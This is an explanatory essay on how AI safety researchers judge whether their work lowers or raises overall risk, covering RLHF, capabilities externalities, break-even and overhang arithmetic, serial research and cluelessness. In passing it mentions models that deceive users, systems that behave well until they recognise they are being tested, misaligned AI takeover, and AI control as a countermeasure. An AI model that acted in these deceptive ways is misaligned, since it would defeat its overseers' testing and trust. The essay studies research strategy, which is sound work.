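# How AI Safety Researchers Judge Whether Their Own Work Lowers or Raises Risk

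## What it means for safety research to be net positive

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence less likely to cause serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some of its results also make AI systems more capable, easier to sell or easier to misuse. Researchers therefore ask whether a given piece of work lowers or raises the overall risk from AI, and they often disagree.

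A language model from 2022 shows how one method can do both. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what users ask. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story requests. OpenAI's alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, used human ratings to train a version called InstructGPT, which wrote the story. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT was now the default for paying developers, the first time the company had put its alignment research into a product.

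The InstructGPT models made up facts less often than GPT-3 and were also better to use. The people OpenAI hired to rate answers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the extra training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. It concludes that alignment was a better use of resources than a bigger model, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. It also reports that InstructGPT, when asked outright for toxic text, produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. Later that year OpenAI (2022) used the same methods, with small changes to the data collection, to train ChatGPT. Researchers still argue over whether training on human feedback has done more good than harm.

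The overlap between safety and product was partly deliberate. OpenAI's researchers wanted a low "alignment tax", the performance a model loses through alignment, because developers may not adopt a technique that makes their models worse. If a safety technique is commercially attractive, it spreads for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Capabilities, side effects and counterfactuals

Capabilities are what an AI system can do across general tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning. A capabilities externality is an increase in capabilities, or in the speed of AI progress, that comes as a side effect of safety research. The term borrows from economics, where an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies it to researchers who want to raise a model's score on some safety measure. They might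 raise the score without changing the model's general ability, or they might make the model more capable overall, so that the safety score rises along with everything else. In the second case, it is unclear whether anyone is safer, because greater intelligence helps a model avoid mistakes but also lets it do more damage. The paper does not treat capabilities as bad in themselves. Other writers use the term more broadly to include the people and money that safety work brings into AI.

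The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. InstructGPT should therefore be compared with whatever OpenAI or a competitor would have released instead, not with GPT-3. By early 2022, other groups had already trained language models to follow instructions, using academic datasets known as FLAN and T0. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those datasets, its raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78 and 79 percent of the time. InstructGPT was well ahead, but other groups were working on the same problem, so its counterfactual effect is its advantage over the likely alternative for as long as that advantage would have lasted.

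Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argued in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*) that if everyone worried about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would fill the gap. If he is right, a safety paper that speeds AI up does less harm than it seems to. But it is easy to overlook that the paper also does less good than it seems to if somebody else would soon have found the same safety result.

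Safety research is net positive if the overall risk from AI, counting the work's harmful side effects, is lower than it would be without the work. The work's sign is whether its net effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). Working out the sign means weighing the safety gained against harms such as the time lost if dangerous AI arrives sooner.

### The research in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method behind InstructGPT. People first write good answers for a language model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learns from the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the reward model scores new answers from the language model, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who agreed with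 one another about 73 percent of the time. RLHF appeals to safety researchers because what people want from a machine is too subjective for a simple automatic score. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so training towards their preferences can amount to training for general intelligence. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which makes it hard to say how much capability RLHF added.

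Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A modern AI system is a neural network, made up of numbers set by training rather than by programmers, and nobody can simply read off from them why the system gave a particular answer. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes the branch called mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to find the computational mechanisms underneath a network's capabilities. With good enough tools, an inspector might catch a model deceiving its users even when its answers look fine. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) raises the opposing worry that people who understand a system better can usually improve it more easily. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that studies of particular networks had so far caused very few capability gains, but suspected that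 this was only because the tools were still too weak to be useful to anyone.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, often focusing on dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators set the model tasks, try to draw out its best performance and score the results to inform developers and governments. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a cleverer prompt or a determined attacker might still bring the ability out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the general point that mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what nobody can make it do. Developers can also use a good test of a dangerous skill to train models to perform better at it. Schmied (2026), in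 *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, reports that people now worry about evaluations and interpretability advancing capabilities, as they earlier did about RLHF.

### Differential progress

If a result advances both safety and capabilities, researchers can ask which it advances more. Differential progress means advancing safety more than the capabilities that create the danger. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted in *Existential Risks* (2002) that bans would work. He argued that somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating nanobot could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up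 beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should get ahead of biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should be in place before many independent powers can build nanobots.

The order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive matters separately from how soon they arrive. Suppose a weapon is due in 2040 and the defence against it in 2045, which leaves five years of exposure. Research that brings both forward by three years still leaves five years of exposure. If research instead brings the weapon forward by one year and the defence by seven, the defence arrives first and there is no exposure. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of missile defence, where it matters greatly whether an effective shield comes before or after many countries deploy intercontinental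 missiles.

Speed still matters because some defences do not come from research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that human and institutional responses to advanced AI may not accelerate when AI progress does. If the defence in the example is a law or a trained inspectorate that will not be ready until 2045 regardless of what anyone discovers, developing the weapon sooner only lengthens the time people are exposed to it without a defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety research itself. Faster development leaves less time at each level of capability, so researchers can expect to make less safety progress before the next level arrives.

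Bostrom applied the principle to AI by arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could give advice on policy and shorten the period between dangerous nanobots and adequate defences. He also thought that nanotechnology arriving first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His argument about the order works if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it comes, but much AI safety research assumes that time to prepare changes the danger. Whether the principle favours hurrying AI or delaying it therefore depends on the forecast used with it.

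Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) presented the idea to a policy audience in *Differential technology development*. Their announcement, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credits Bostrom and describes the paper as, to their knowledge, the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. Their model case is climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies reduces the risk from older ones. They want funders and governments to favour safety technologies (which make a risky technology less dangerous), defensive technologies (which protect people from it) and substitutes (which do the same job at lower risk). This requires predicting a technology's effects and changing when it arrives, both of which they conclude are "sometimes viable". The original working paper proposed a "principle", a revision offered one "lens"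 among others, and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the name "differential technology development" altogether.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same idea to individual research projects. They argue that because models may get safer in some respects simply by becoming more capable, safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default.

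### Routes from a safety result to added risk

A safety result can add to risk in at least six ways:

- The work may improve models directly: Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits close study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, with numerous fundamental improvements.
- A finding may give ideas to people who build more capable systems, as *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes for a model design called Hungry Hungry Hippos, whose inventors drew on interpretability results.
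- A model that reliably does what customers ask is easier to sell, so companies put it to use sooner.
- Safety work can attract talent and money to AI, and Schmied notes that it contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- A model that follows instructions well also follows harmful ones, and *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods for their own ends.
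- Work that looks better than it is may persuade a developer or regulator that an unsafe system is ready for release.

The evidence for these six risks is uneven. InstructGPT alone provides measurements of easier misuse and a clear example of quick adoption. The Hungry Hungry Hippos case is real but small, and according to the case study itself, the work will probably have little effect on how soon advanced AI arrives. The concern about false reassurance rests more on argument than on a documented case. Schmied's list also extends well beyond these six, to political polarisation, great-power conflict and the possibility that AI systems themselves can be wronged.

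### Three separate questions

Someone who asks whether a piece of safety research is good may want to know whether it helps at all, does more good than harm, or is the best use of the researcher's time. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The evidence that InstructGPT helped at all was mixed. It was somewhat more truthful than GPT-3, less toxic only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and no less biased. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* says researchers should treat claims of this sort as conjectures that must survive severe attempts to break them, and should pay more attention to the 0.1 percent of cases that failed than to the 99.9 percent that passed. Work that falls short of this standard may still do harm, since people may rely on it.

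A method can meet that standard and still do more harm than good, for instance if it fixes a real fault but also speeds the arrival of much more dangerous systems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats whether alignment work increases the risk of misuse as a contingent empirical question, and recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of it. Finding a harm does not settle whether the work is net positive, though. *Position* rejects a halt to alignment research despite its own warning, citing the higher stakes as AI systems act with less supervision and suicides that reports have linked to badly aligned chatbots. People who estimate the odds of net benefit do not sound confident. Schmied quotes Karnofsky as putting the odds that his actions do good at "worse than 51/49", meaning barely better than even. Schmied very tentatively puts the chance that AI safety as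 a whole has been net positive so far at perhaps 60 percent, and neither estimate comes with a calculation.

Whether work is net positive is a separate question from whether it is the best use of a researcher's time, which depends on what else that person could be doing. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest judging a problem by its importance (how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress), its neglectedness (how little others have explored it) and its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). A useful paper on a crowded problem can be net positive and still a poor choice. A line of work can therefore waste talent without being harmful, and evidence that it lowers risk is not enough to show that more people should join. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, one of several people whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thinks the choice of what to study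 matters more than the choice of what to publish, because most research that would directly cause harm if published is probably not worth doing.

Nielsen faced both comparisons at once. He had worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later came to doubt that he should have. He considered taking his book on neural networks offline, which would have made sense only if the book was still doing net harm that other textbooks would not do in its place. He also considered changing careers or becoming an activist against AI. That choice depended on what else he could do with his time, not on the book's effects.

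## Weighing safety gained against time lost

A safety result that also speeds up AI adds to what people know about making AI safe, but it removes some of the days on which everybody else would have gone on working on the problem. Researchers can count both effects in the same unit, days of work by the whole safety field, and subtract one from the other:

*Net effect = safety progress added − safety progress lost because dangerous AI arrives sooner*

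The formula takes the safety gained and subtracts the harm done by bringing dangerous AI forward, which leaves less time to prepare. It is crude, but anyone who uses it has to say how many days sooner they think dangerous AI would arrive. People who worry that safety research also advances AI capabilities often don't give a number.

### The break-even point

In a field of 1,000 equally productive safety researchers, one researcher's year of work equals about 0.37 days (365 ÷ 1,000) of the whole field's work. If dangerous AI arrives a day early, the field loses a day's work. One researcher's year therefore breaks even if it brings dangerous AI forward by 0.37 days, or just under nine hours.

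AI takes decades to develop, so it is easy to imagine an influential paper speeding it up by more than nine hours. But nine hours is also a lot for one person to take off the schedule of a worldwide industry. The threshold shrinks as the field grows, because each lost day then takes working time from more people. With 10,000 researchers, it is about 53 minutes.

A safety result can bring AI forward by only so much before it does net harm, and that threshold depends on how much the result is worth and how much other people are preparing. If only the safety field's preparation counts, the threshold is nine hours for a result worth one ordinary researcher-year and 3.7 days for a result worth ten. If legislators, security engineers and everyone else together do nine times as much useful preparation per day as the safety field does, each lost day removes ten times as much preparation, and the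 threshold for one researcher-year drops to 53 minutes.

Some safety progress also depends on AI progress, and that part is not lost when AI speeds up. *Against racing to AGI* describes this argument as part of the case it opposes. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because findings about weak ones may not carry over, and advanced AI could eventually do alignment research. If half of the field's progress comes from having better models, speeding up AI by a day loses only half a day of safety work, and the threshold doubles to 0.73 days.

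The safety gain may also be zero. Any acceleration then makes the work net negative, but the main problem is that the work doesn't improve safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, wrote in *AMA Paul Christiano alignment researcher* (2021) that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, the possibility that their work doesn't matter is typically far more important than the possibility that it does net harm.

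### How far safety researchers speed AI up

Christiano has also put rough numbers on the acceleration cost of the safety field as a whole. His estimate multiplies three quantities:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1 to 10 percent.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would do by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent.
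- C is how many months of safety research it would take to make up for one month of acceleration. He guessed 10.

In a month, the safety field produces a month of safety progress and brings capabilities forward by A × B months, each of which does C harm. The harm is therefore A × B × C as a share of the benefit, or 1 to 10 percent on his figures. He then lowered his estimate to about 1 percent, mainly because he thinks capabilities research accounts for less than 30 percent of what brings advanced AI closer. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers.

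If A is 1 percent, the safety field of 1,000 implies 100,000 AI researchers in all. An average safety researcher then brings AI forward by about 32 seconds a year, well below the break-even point of 53 minutes when C is 10. On these numbers, most safety researchers could stop worrying about speeding up AI.

But the answer depends heavily on B, and Christiano reports that many people concerned about safety would put it much higher. Some seem to think B is 10, meaning that good alignment work speeds up capabilities ten times as much as ordinary capabilities work does. If B is 10 instead of 0.1, the harm equals the benefit when safety researchers are only 1 percent of the total, and is ten times the benefit when they are 10 percent. Nobody has measured B for the field.

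Christiano argues that B is low partly because many people are already pushing AI forward as fast as they can. They compete for the same chips, money and trained staff, so each additional person contributes less. He guessed that moving an extra 10 percent of researchers into capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3 percent, and safety researchers aren't trying to speed it up.

He also suspects double counting. People credit faster AI progress to new ideas, new recruits, media attention, popular products, investment and hardware, and the most extreme of these claims together seem to him to explain far more than 100 percent of the variation in the pace of progress. The warning is fair, but the total can exceed 100 percent without anyone having miscounted. If a model needs both a new chip and a new training method, the lack of either would prevent it, so each has a counterfactual effect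 equal to the whole. It is a mistake to add such effects together, or to forget that someone else might soon have supplied the missing part.

Having a language model write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain of thought, improves the answers considerably. According to Christiano, several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. A safety researcher who published the idea would have brought it forward by only weeks.

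Critics of the head count reply that averages hide a few very large effects. If 999 of the 1,000 researchers have no influence on the speed of AI and the last one brings it forward by a year, that one person has cancelled a year's work by the entire field. The critics cite as possible examples the safety-minded founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies responsible for a large part of the past decade's progress. They add that someone who thinks carefully about what advanced AI will look like may give others a plan for building it.

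Christiano concedes that people who care about safety may well have accelerated AI, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But he says they did so deliberately, by spending money on larger models sooner than others would have, not as a by-product of safety research. That is a good reason to leave the founding of companies out of an estimate of B for an ordinary interpretability paper. It doesn't remove the concern for a researcher deciding whether to join such a company, or show whether a particular safety method will be one of the exceptions.

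### Time that comes back later

The break-even model assumes that all days are equally valuable and that a lost day can't be regained. Christiano disputes both assumptions. In 2023, while arguing for publishing more evaluation results, he said that speeding AI up now can slow it down later, when time is more valuable.

His main example was language model agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a long task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and good agent design mattered a lot, many cheap improvements would go unmade. This unused potential for progress is called an overhang. It builds up while people neglect an area, and they can later release it quickly. Once agents became profitable, investment would rise sharply and AI would improve very fast for a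 while. If people make the cheap improvements early, AI is better today but has less room to improve suddenly later.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by a day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, because by then many more people will be working on the risks, they will be able to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments will be paying more attention.

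Let *r* be the time returned for each day of acceleration, and *w* the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net effect of the acceleration, measured in present days, is:

*r* × *w* − 1

At Christiano's central values this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the gain exactly cancels the loss. If no time comes back, the result is −1, and if 0.9 of a day comes back, it is +0.8. The sign flips within the range that Christiano himself finds plausible. It depends just as much on *w*:

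| Time returned (*r*) | Later day worth 1 day now | Worth 2 days | Worth 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Dangerous AI still arrives sooner in all of these cases. If half a day is returned, dangerous AI arrives half a day earlier. Any benefit comes from having more of the remaining time at a stage when people can use it better.

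The overhang argument cannot justify speeding up everything. If every kind of AI progress moved forward by a day, dangerous AI would arrive a day sooner and no time would come back later. Christiano concludes that the average of *r* across all kinds of progress must be zero, with neglected areas above zero and heavily funded ones below. He puts software above zero and the supply of better chips well below. A negative *r* means that acceleration now causes further acceleration later. If *r* is −0.5 and later days are worth twice as much, each day of acceleration now loses the equivalent of two present days. Anyone who defends their work by pointing to an overhang therefore needs to show that the area is neglected compared with the rest of AI.

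Christiano applies the same reasoning to the past. If people had somehow trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and worse computers, he thinks the world would now be safer. Developers would already have used up the cheap ways of scaling, and further progress would be slower, more expensive and easier to regulate. But in 2023 he judged further acceleration harmful in expectation, though less so than many people feared, because society was by then putting much more effort into understanding and adapting to AI. He was also hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents for safety's sake, since many others were already trying to improve them.

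The obvious objection is that acceleration now might bring more acceleration later, because an impressive product attracts investors and students who then produce more progress. Christiano had heard this claim but had not seen anyone set out the argument for it, and he thought the previous ten years suggested the opposite. The time regained from a later slowdown is also useful only if it comes before a dangerous system does. If the easy improvements are enough to produce such a system, developers will build it before those improvements run out.

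Commenters on Soares (2022), *A note about differential technological development*, had a related disagreement. One thought the key quantity was the gap between when people understand the basic shape of advanced AI and when strong superintelligence arrives, and guessed that each doubling of this gap might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another replied that the gap is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. If so, there may be no late, well-informed period in which to use any time regained.

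### Research that more people cannot finish sooner

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he wrote the post, raises another objection to the break-even model. In that model, a researcher can make up for lost time by adding enough safety work. Soares argues that some alignment work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, and that no number of extra people can replace the years it takes.

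Soares gives a toy example about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans across all kinds of thinking. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, for instance with 180 researchers over five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces of work that can proceed side by side, but each takes 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody brings it forward by two years, there is too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if that person also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities.

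As a rule of thumb, he counts observing the behaviour of existing models as mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once, and theory as mostly serial, because researchers may have to wait for somebody to find the right concepts. He compares such theoretical work to Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. He suspects that alignment may need several advances of this kind, one after another, perhaps with a new generation of researchers each time. He is therefore more favourable towards some theoretical projects that might also advance capabilities, provided the researchers are careful about what they publish.

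In the toy example, moving AGI from 26 years away to 25 does no harm, but moving it from 25 to 24 loses everything because the serial work doesn't finish in time. Nobody knows the actual dates, so a researcher has to think in probabilities. Suppose AGI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year around the time the serial work finishes. Bringing it forward by two years then adds 6 percentage points to the chance that it arrives too early, while bringing it forward by a day adds about 0.008 points. The expected harm from a small acceleration is therefore still small, but the parallel work that was supposed to compensate for it has no value if the serial work doesn't finish.

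Christiano disagrees with Soares that alignment work is serial while capabilities work is parallel, and says Soares offers no real evidence or argument for the contrast. The evidence is thin, since the toy numbers are invented and the historical cases come from mathematics and physics. One commenter on the post called such theoretical work almost uniquely serial among human activities, and noted that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody does. This reply is reasonable if a solution needs a new theory, but it does not show that a new theory is needed. Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment might be enough if it stays slightly ahead of capabilities, with each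 generation of aligned AI helping researchers align the next.

Capabilities research may have serial parts too. If it does, only work on those parts brings AGI closer, and a safety researcher who contributes to the parallel parts does little harm. One possible serial part came up in the discussion of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI*. Capabilities researchers need to measure what their systems can do, which becomes very slow once the systems can do tasks that take a week. They then have to speed up the tests or find a quicker measure that predicts the results. Automation could shorten the serial work in alignment. Thinking that would take people 25 years could take less time if AI systems can do much of it faster, although the same systems could also speed up capabilities research.

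Even someone who accepts the distinction between serial and parallel work may not be able to apply it. Interpretability looks parallel when many people are examining many networks, but working out how to interpret a new kind of network at all may be serial. Another commenter noted that people may have to do parallel work before they can discover which serial problems matter. Soares's argument establishes at most that a large quantity of safety work does not automatically make up for lost time.

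### When the sign stays uncertain

If the net effect changes sign within the plausible range, a researcher can first check whether this matters for the project at hand. Let *s* be the safety progress a project adds and *a* the days by which it brings dangerous AI forward. The total is then:

*s* + *a* × (*r* × *w* − 1)

Sensitivity analysis means varying one quantity at a time to see which ones change the answer. With *w* at 2, a project that adds the usual 0.37 field-days and brings AI forward by 0.1 days has a total of +0.27 if none of the lost time comes back and +0.45 if 90% of it does, so it is net positive anywhere in Christiano's range. If the same project brings AI forward by a full day, the total runs from −0.63 to +1.17, and whether it is net positive depends on *r*. The dispute about overhangs therefore doesn't change the answer for projects with small side effects, and the researcher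 should put the effort into estimating *a*.

It may be worth learning more about *r* before starting the project with the larger side effect. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The three totals are −0.63, +0.37 and +1.17 field-days, which average about +0.30, so a researcher who has to decide now should proceed. A researcher who could learn *r* first would cancel the project if *r* were 0, which raises the average to about +0.51. Learning *r* first is therefore worth about 0.21 field-days. In a field of 1,000 people, that is more than 200 days of one researcher's time, or over half the time the project itself would take.

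This is an upper limit, because no study will reveal *r* exactly. The value of *r* concerns how AI would have developed in a world nobody can observe. Waiting still has some value, since a researcher can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to follow a simple rule, which is to keep capabilities externalities to a minimum. One attraction of this rule is that it doesn't depend on the arithmetic above, where almost every number is a guess and researchers who want to continue their own project can usually find guesses that justify it. Christiano objects that reliability and honesty make AI products more useful almost by definition, so researchers who avoided anything with a commercial benefit would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

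### Cluelessness

Sensitivity analysis works if people can say which values are reasonable and roughly how likely each one is. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for the long-run effects of an action. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of the problem from a more serious one.

The harmless version arises with any trivial act. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change who meets whom and which children they conceive. Those children and their descendants will do far more good or harm than the original kindness. The actual effects will not cancel out, just as someone who takes many random steps left and right tends to end up further and further from the start. But they do cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally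 plausible one in which not helping her does. A person can therefore ignore the unforeseeable effects and decide based on the foreseeable ones.

Greaves calls the serious version complex cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to think one option's indirect effects would be systematically better, other reasons to think they would be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. The same is true of the overhang argument, that acceleration uses up easy gains, and the momentum argument, that it attracts investment. They point in opposite directions, but that is no reason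 to set *r* at zero.

Greaves explores the idea that in such cases a rational person should not settle on one set of probabilities, but should keep every set that the evidence allows. She considers three rules for acting on them. Applied to the project that brings AI forward by a full day, with *r* anywhere from 0 to 0.9, they give different answers:

- Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every set of probabilities. The researcher may either proceed or stop.
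- Under the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on any set. The researcher may do neither.
- Under the supervaluational rule, an option is definitely permissible only if it is best on every set, and definitely impermissible only if it is best on none. Here there is no fact about whether the researcher may proceed.

This summary of the supervaluational rule fits a choice between two options.

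Greaves finds that rule the most promising of the three because it best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. The researcher has to choose a particular action even though it remains indeterminate which actions are permissible.

However, she is not sure how serious the problem is. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people use their judgment and decide. Perhaps people should settle on the probabilities that seem best to them and act on those. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) is more pessimistic and argues that her distinction between the harmless and serious versions of the problem fails.

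DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem and applies it to AI safety. Unawareness means that people have not thought of many of the possible outcomes and can picture the others only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a huge range of futures of very different value. Under DiGiovanni's rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable way of filling in the details. If neither option meets this test, nobody can rank them by their total consequences.

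DiGiovanni's worked example is AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. It might reduce the chance of an AI takeover, but it might also make companies complacent or draw researchers away from something better. DiGiovanni assumes that AI control could lower the chance of a future run by misaligned AI by up to 2 percentage points or raise it by up to 1, and gives similar ranges for other outcomes. AI control is net positive at some values in these ranges and net negative at others. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up, and says that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges.

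Ranges that include both help and harm were likely to produce this result, so the argument depends on whether the ranges have to be so wide. DiGiovanni quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think that no reasonable set of probabilities would make work on AI risk almost worthless. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire. The considerations people have thought of may also be a biased sample, since people who like to act will tend to notice reasons for acting. This is a good reason to distrust a confident estimate, but it is less clear that this rules out a best guess, especially for a project with a large safety gain and small side effects.

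DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, replies to a range of critics, including those who object that everyday decisions involve unknown possibilities too, yet people are not clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni responds that people understand the mechanisms behind everyday choices much better, whereas new considerations have repeatedly reversed conclusions about how to improve the whole future. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited responses to the argument in August 2026.

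What a researcher should do depends on which parts of the argument they accept. According to DiGiovanni, someone who thinks they can legitimately set aside effects they are clueless about should arguably work on problems with nearer and clearer benefits. Someone who believes in acting on a best guess should weigh as many remote considerations as possible, including the awkward ones. Someone who accepts most of the argument might still save money until the situation is clearer, if they think they can justify this without arbitrary guesses. Someone who accepts all of it still has reasons to be honest and compassionate that do not depend on adding up every consequence of an action.

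## How successful safety research could still raise risk

The break-even model includes only one kind of harm, the earlier arrival of dangerous AI. But a safety technique that doesn't make an AI system more capable can still change what people do with the system. A company may release a system it would otherwise have withheld, or a government may use the technique against its own citizens.

### Fixing the failures that people can see

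An AI system that sometimes deletes its customers' files is hard to sell, so its developer has a reason to hold it back even if nobody has noticed its more serious faults. This leads to an argument against some safety research:

1. Visible faults keep some dangerous systems off the market.
2. Safety researchers fix visible faults first, because those are the ones they can study.
3. Worse faults remain hidden.
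4. Safety research therefore brings to market some dangerous systems that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory.

The argument holds even if the developer knows about the remaining danger. Suppose a company will accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, because it keeps the profits while everybody shares the harm. It is holding back a system with a 20 percent chance of causing one. Safety researchers then reduce the chance to 4 percent and the company releases the system, so the public's risk from it rises from zero to 4 percent.

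This argument is weakest in assuming that the faulty system would otherwise have stayed off the market. If the chance that somebody would have released it anyway is above one in five, the expected risk without the research is above 4 percent, and the research lowers risk overall. Companies do release faulty systems. OpenAI, for example, sold access to GPT-3 for well over a year before InstructGPT replaced it as the default. But GPT-3 was not catastrophically dangerous, and a developer might be more careful with a system that was.

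It also matters whether failures are gradual or sudden. If they are gradual, each generation of AI fails in much the same ways as the last, only somewhat worse. Fixes then carry over at least partly, and people discover the remaining faults while the damage is still small. If failures are sudden, a system might behave well until it gains some new ability, such as recognising when it is being tested, and then fail on a huge scale. Earlier fixes would not help, and years of good behaviour would have made the developer overconfident.

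The argument is therefore strongest if failures are sudden, alignment is very hard and developers do not realise how hard it is. A little more research is then unlikely to solve the problem but may well make the product saleable. If failures are sudden but a solution is within reach, the same research could be extremely valuable because it might complete the solution.

Safety research could also raise risk by improving a company's reputation. A respected safety team may reassure investors and regulators more than its improvements to the company's systems justify. Taken literally, this implies that AI companies should spend less on safety, but a guess about what reassures people is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Outsiders often can't tell a strong safety team from a weak one, and a team that reports dangerous abilities may alarm them instead.

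### When only careful companies adopt safeguards

Some safeguards slow a company down because it has to run more tests and retrain models that fail them. Unless the law requires these safeguards, careful companies will adopt them and fall behind careless ones that don't. Investors prefer the leaders, and the leaders can use their better models to build the next ones, so the gap widens. On this argument, safety researchers who keep discovering new precautions may help the most careless company take the lead.

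This depends on safeguards being burdensome, and some are not. InstructGPT, for instance, needed little extra training and gave customers a better product. Research can also make an existing safeguard less burdensome, which helps careful companies keep up. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a "safety budget", a limit on how much usefulness it will give up for safety. If a company will accept a 10 percent slowdown and researchers halve the slowdown from each safeguard, it can adopt twice as many without slowing down further.

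The budget model works for a developer who shares the researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind. It works less well for a company that acts under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff. As Redwood Research points out, such a company will look for the easiest way to satisfy those people, which may not be the easiest way to reduce risk. A better safety technique may go unused unless outsiders can understand it and check that the company has adopted it.

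The argument also assumes that careful companies stay careful when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game where unsafe development was faster. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A simple game is weak evidence about large companies, but it suggests that a careful company might drop its safeguards rather than let a careless one win. The number of competitors may also matter. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model in which each firm spends a smaller share of its resources on safety as more firms join the race.

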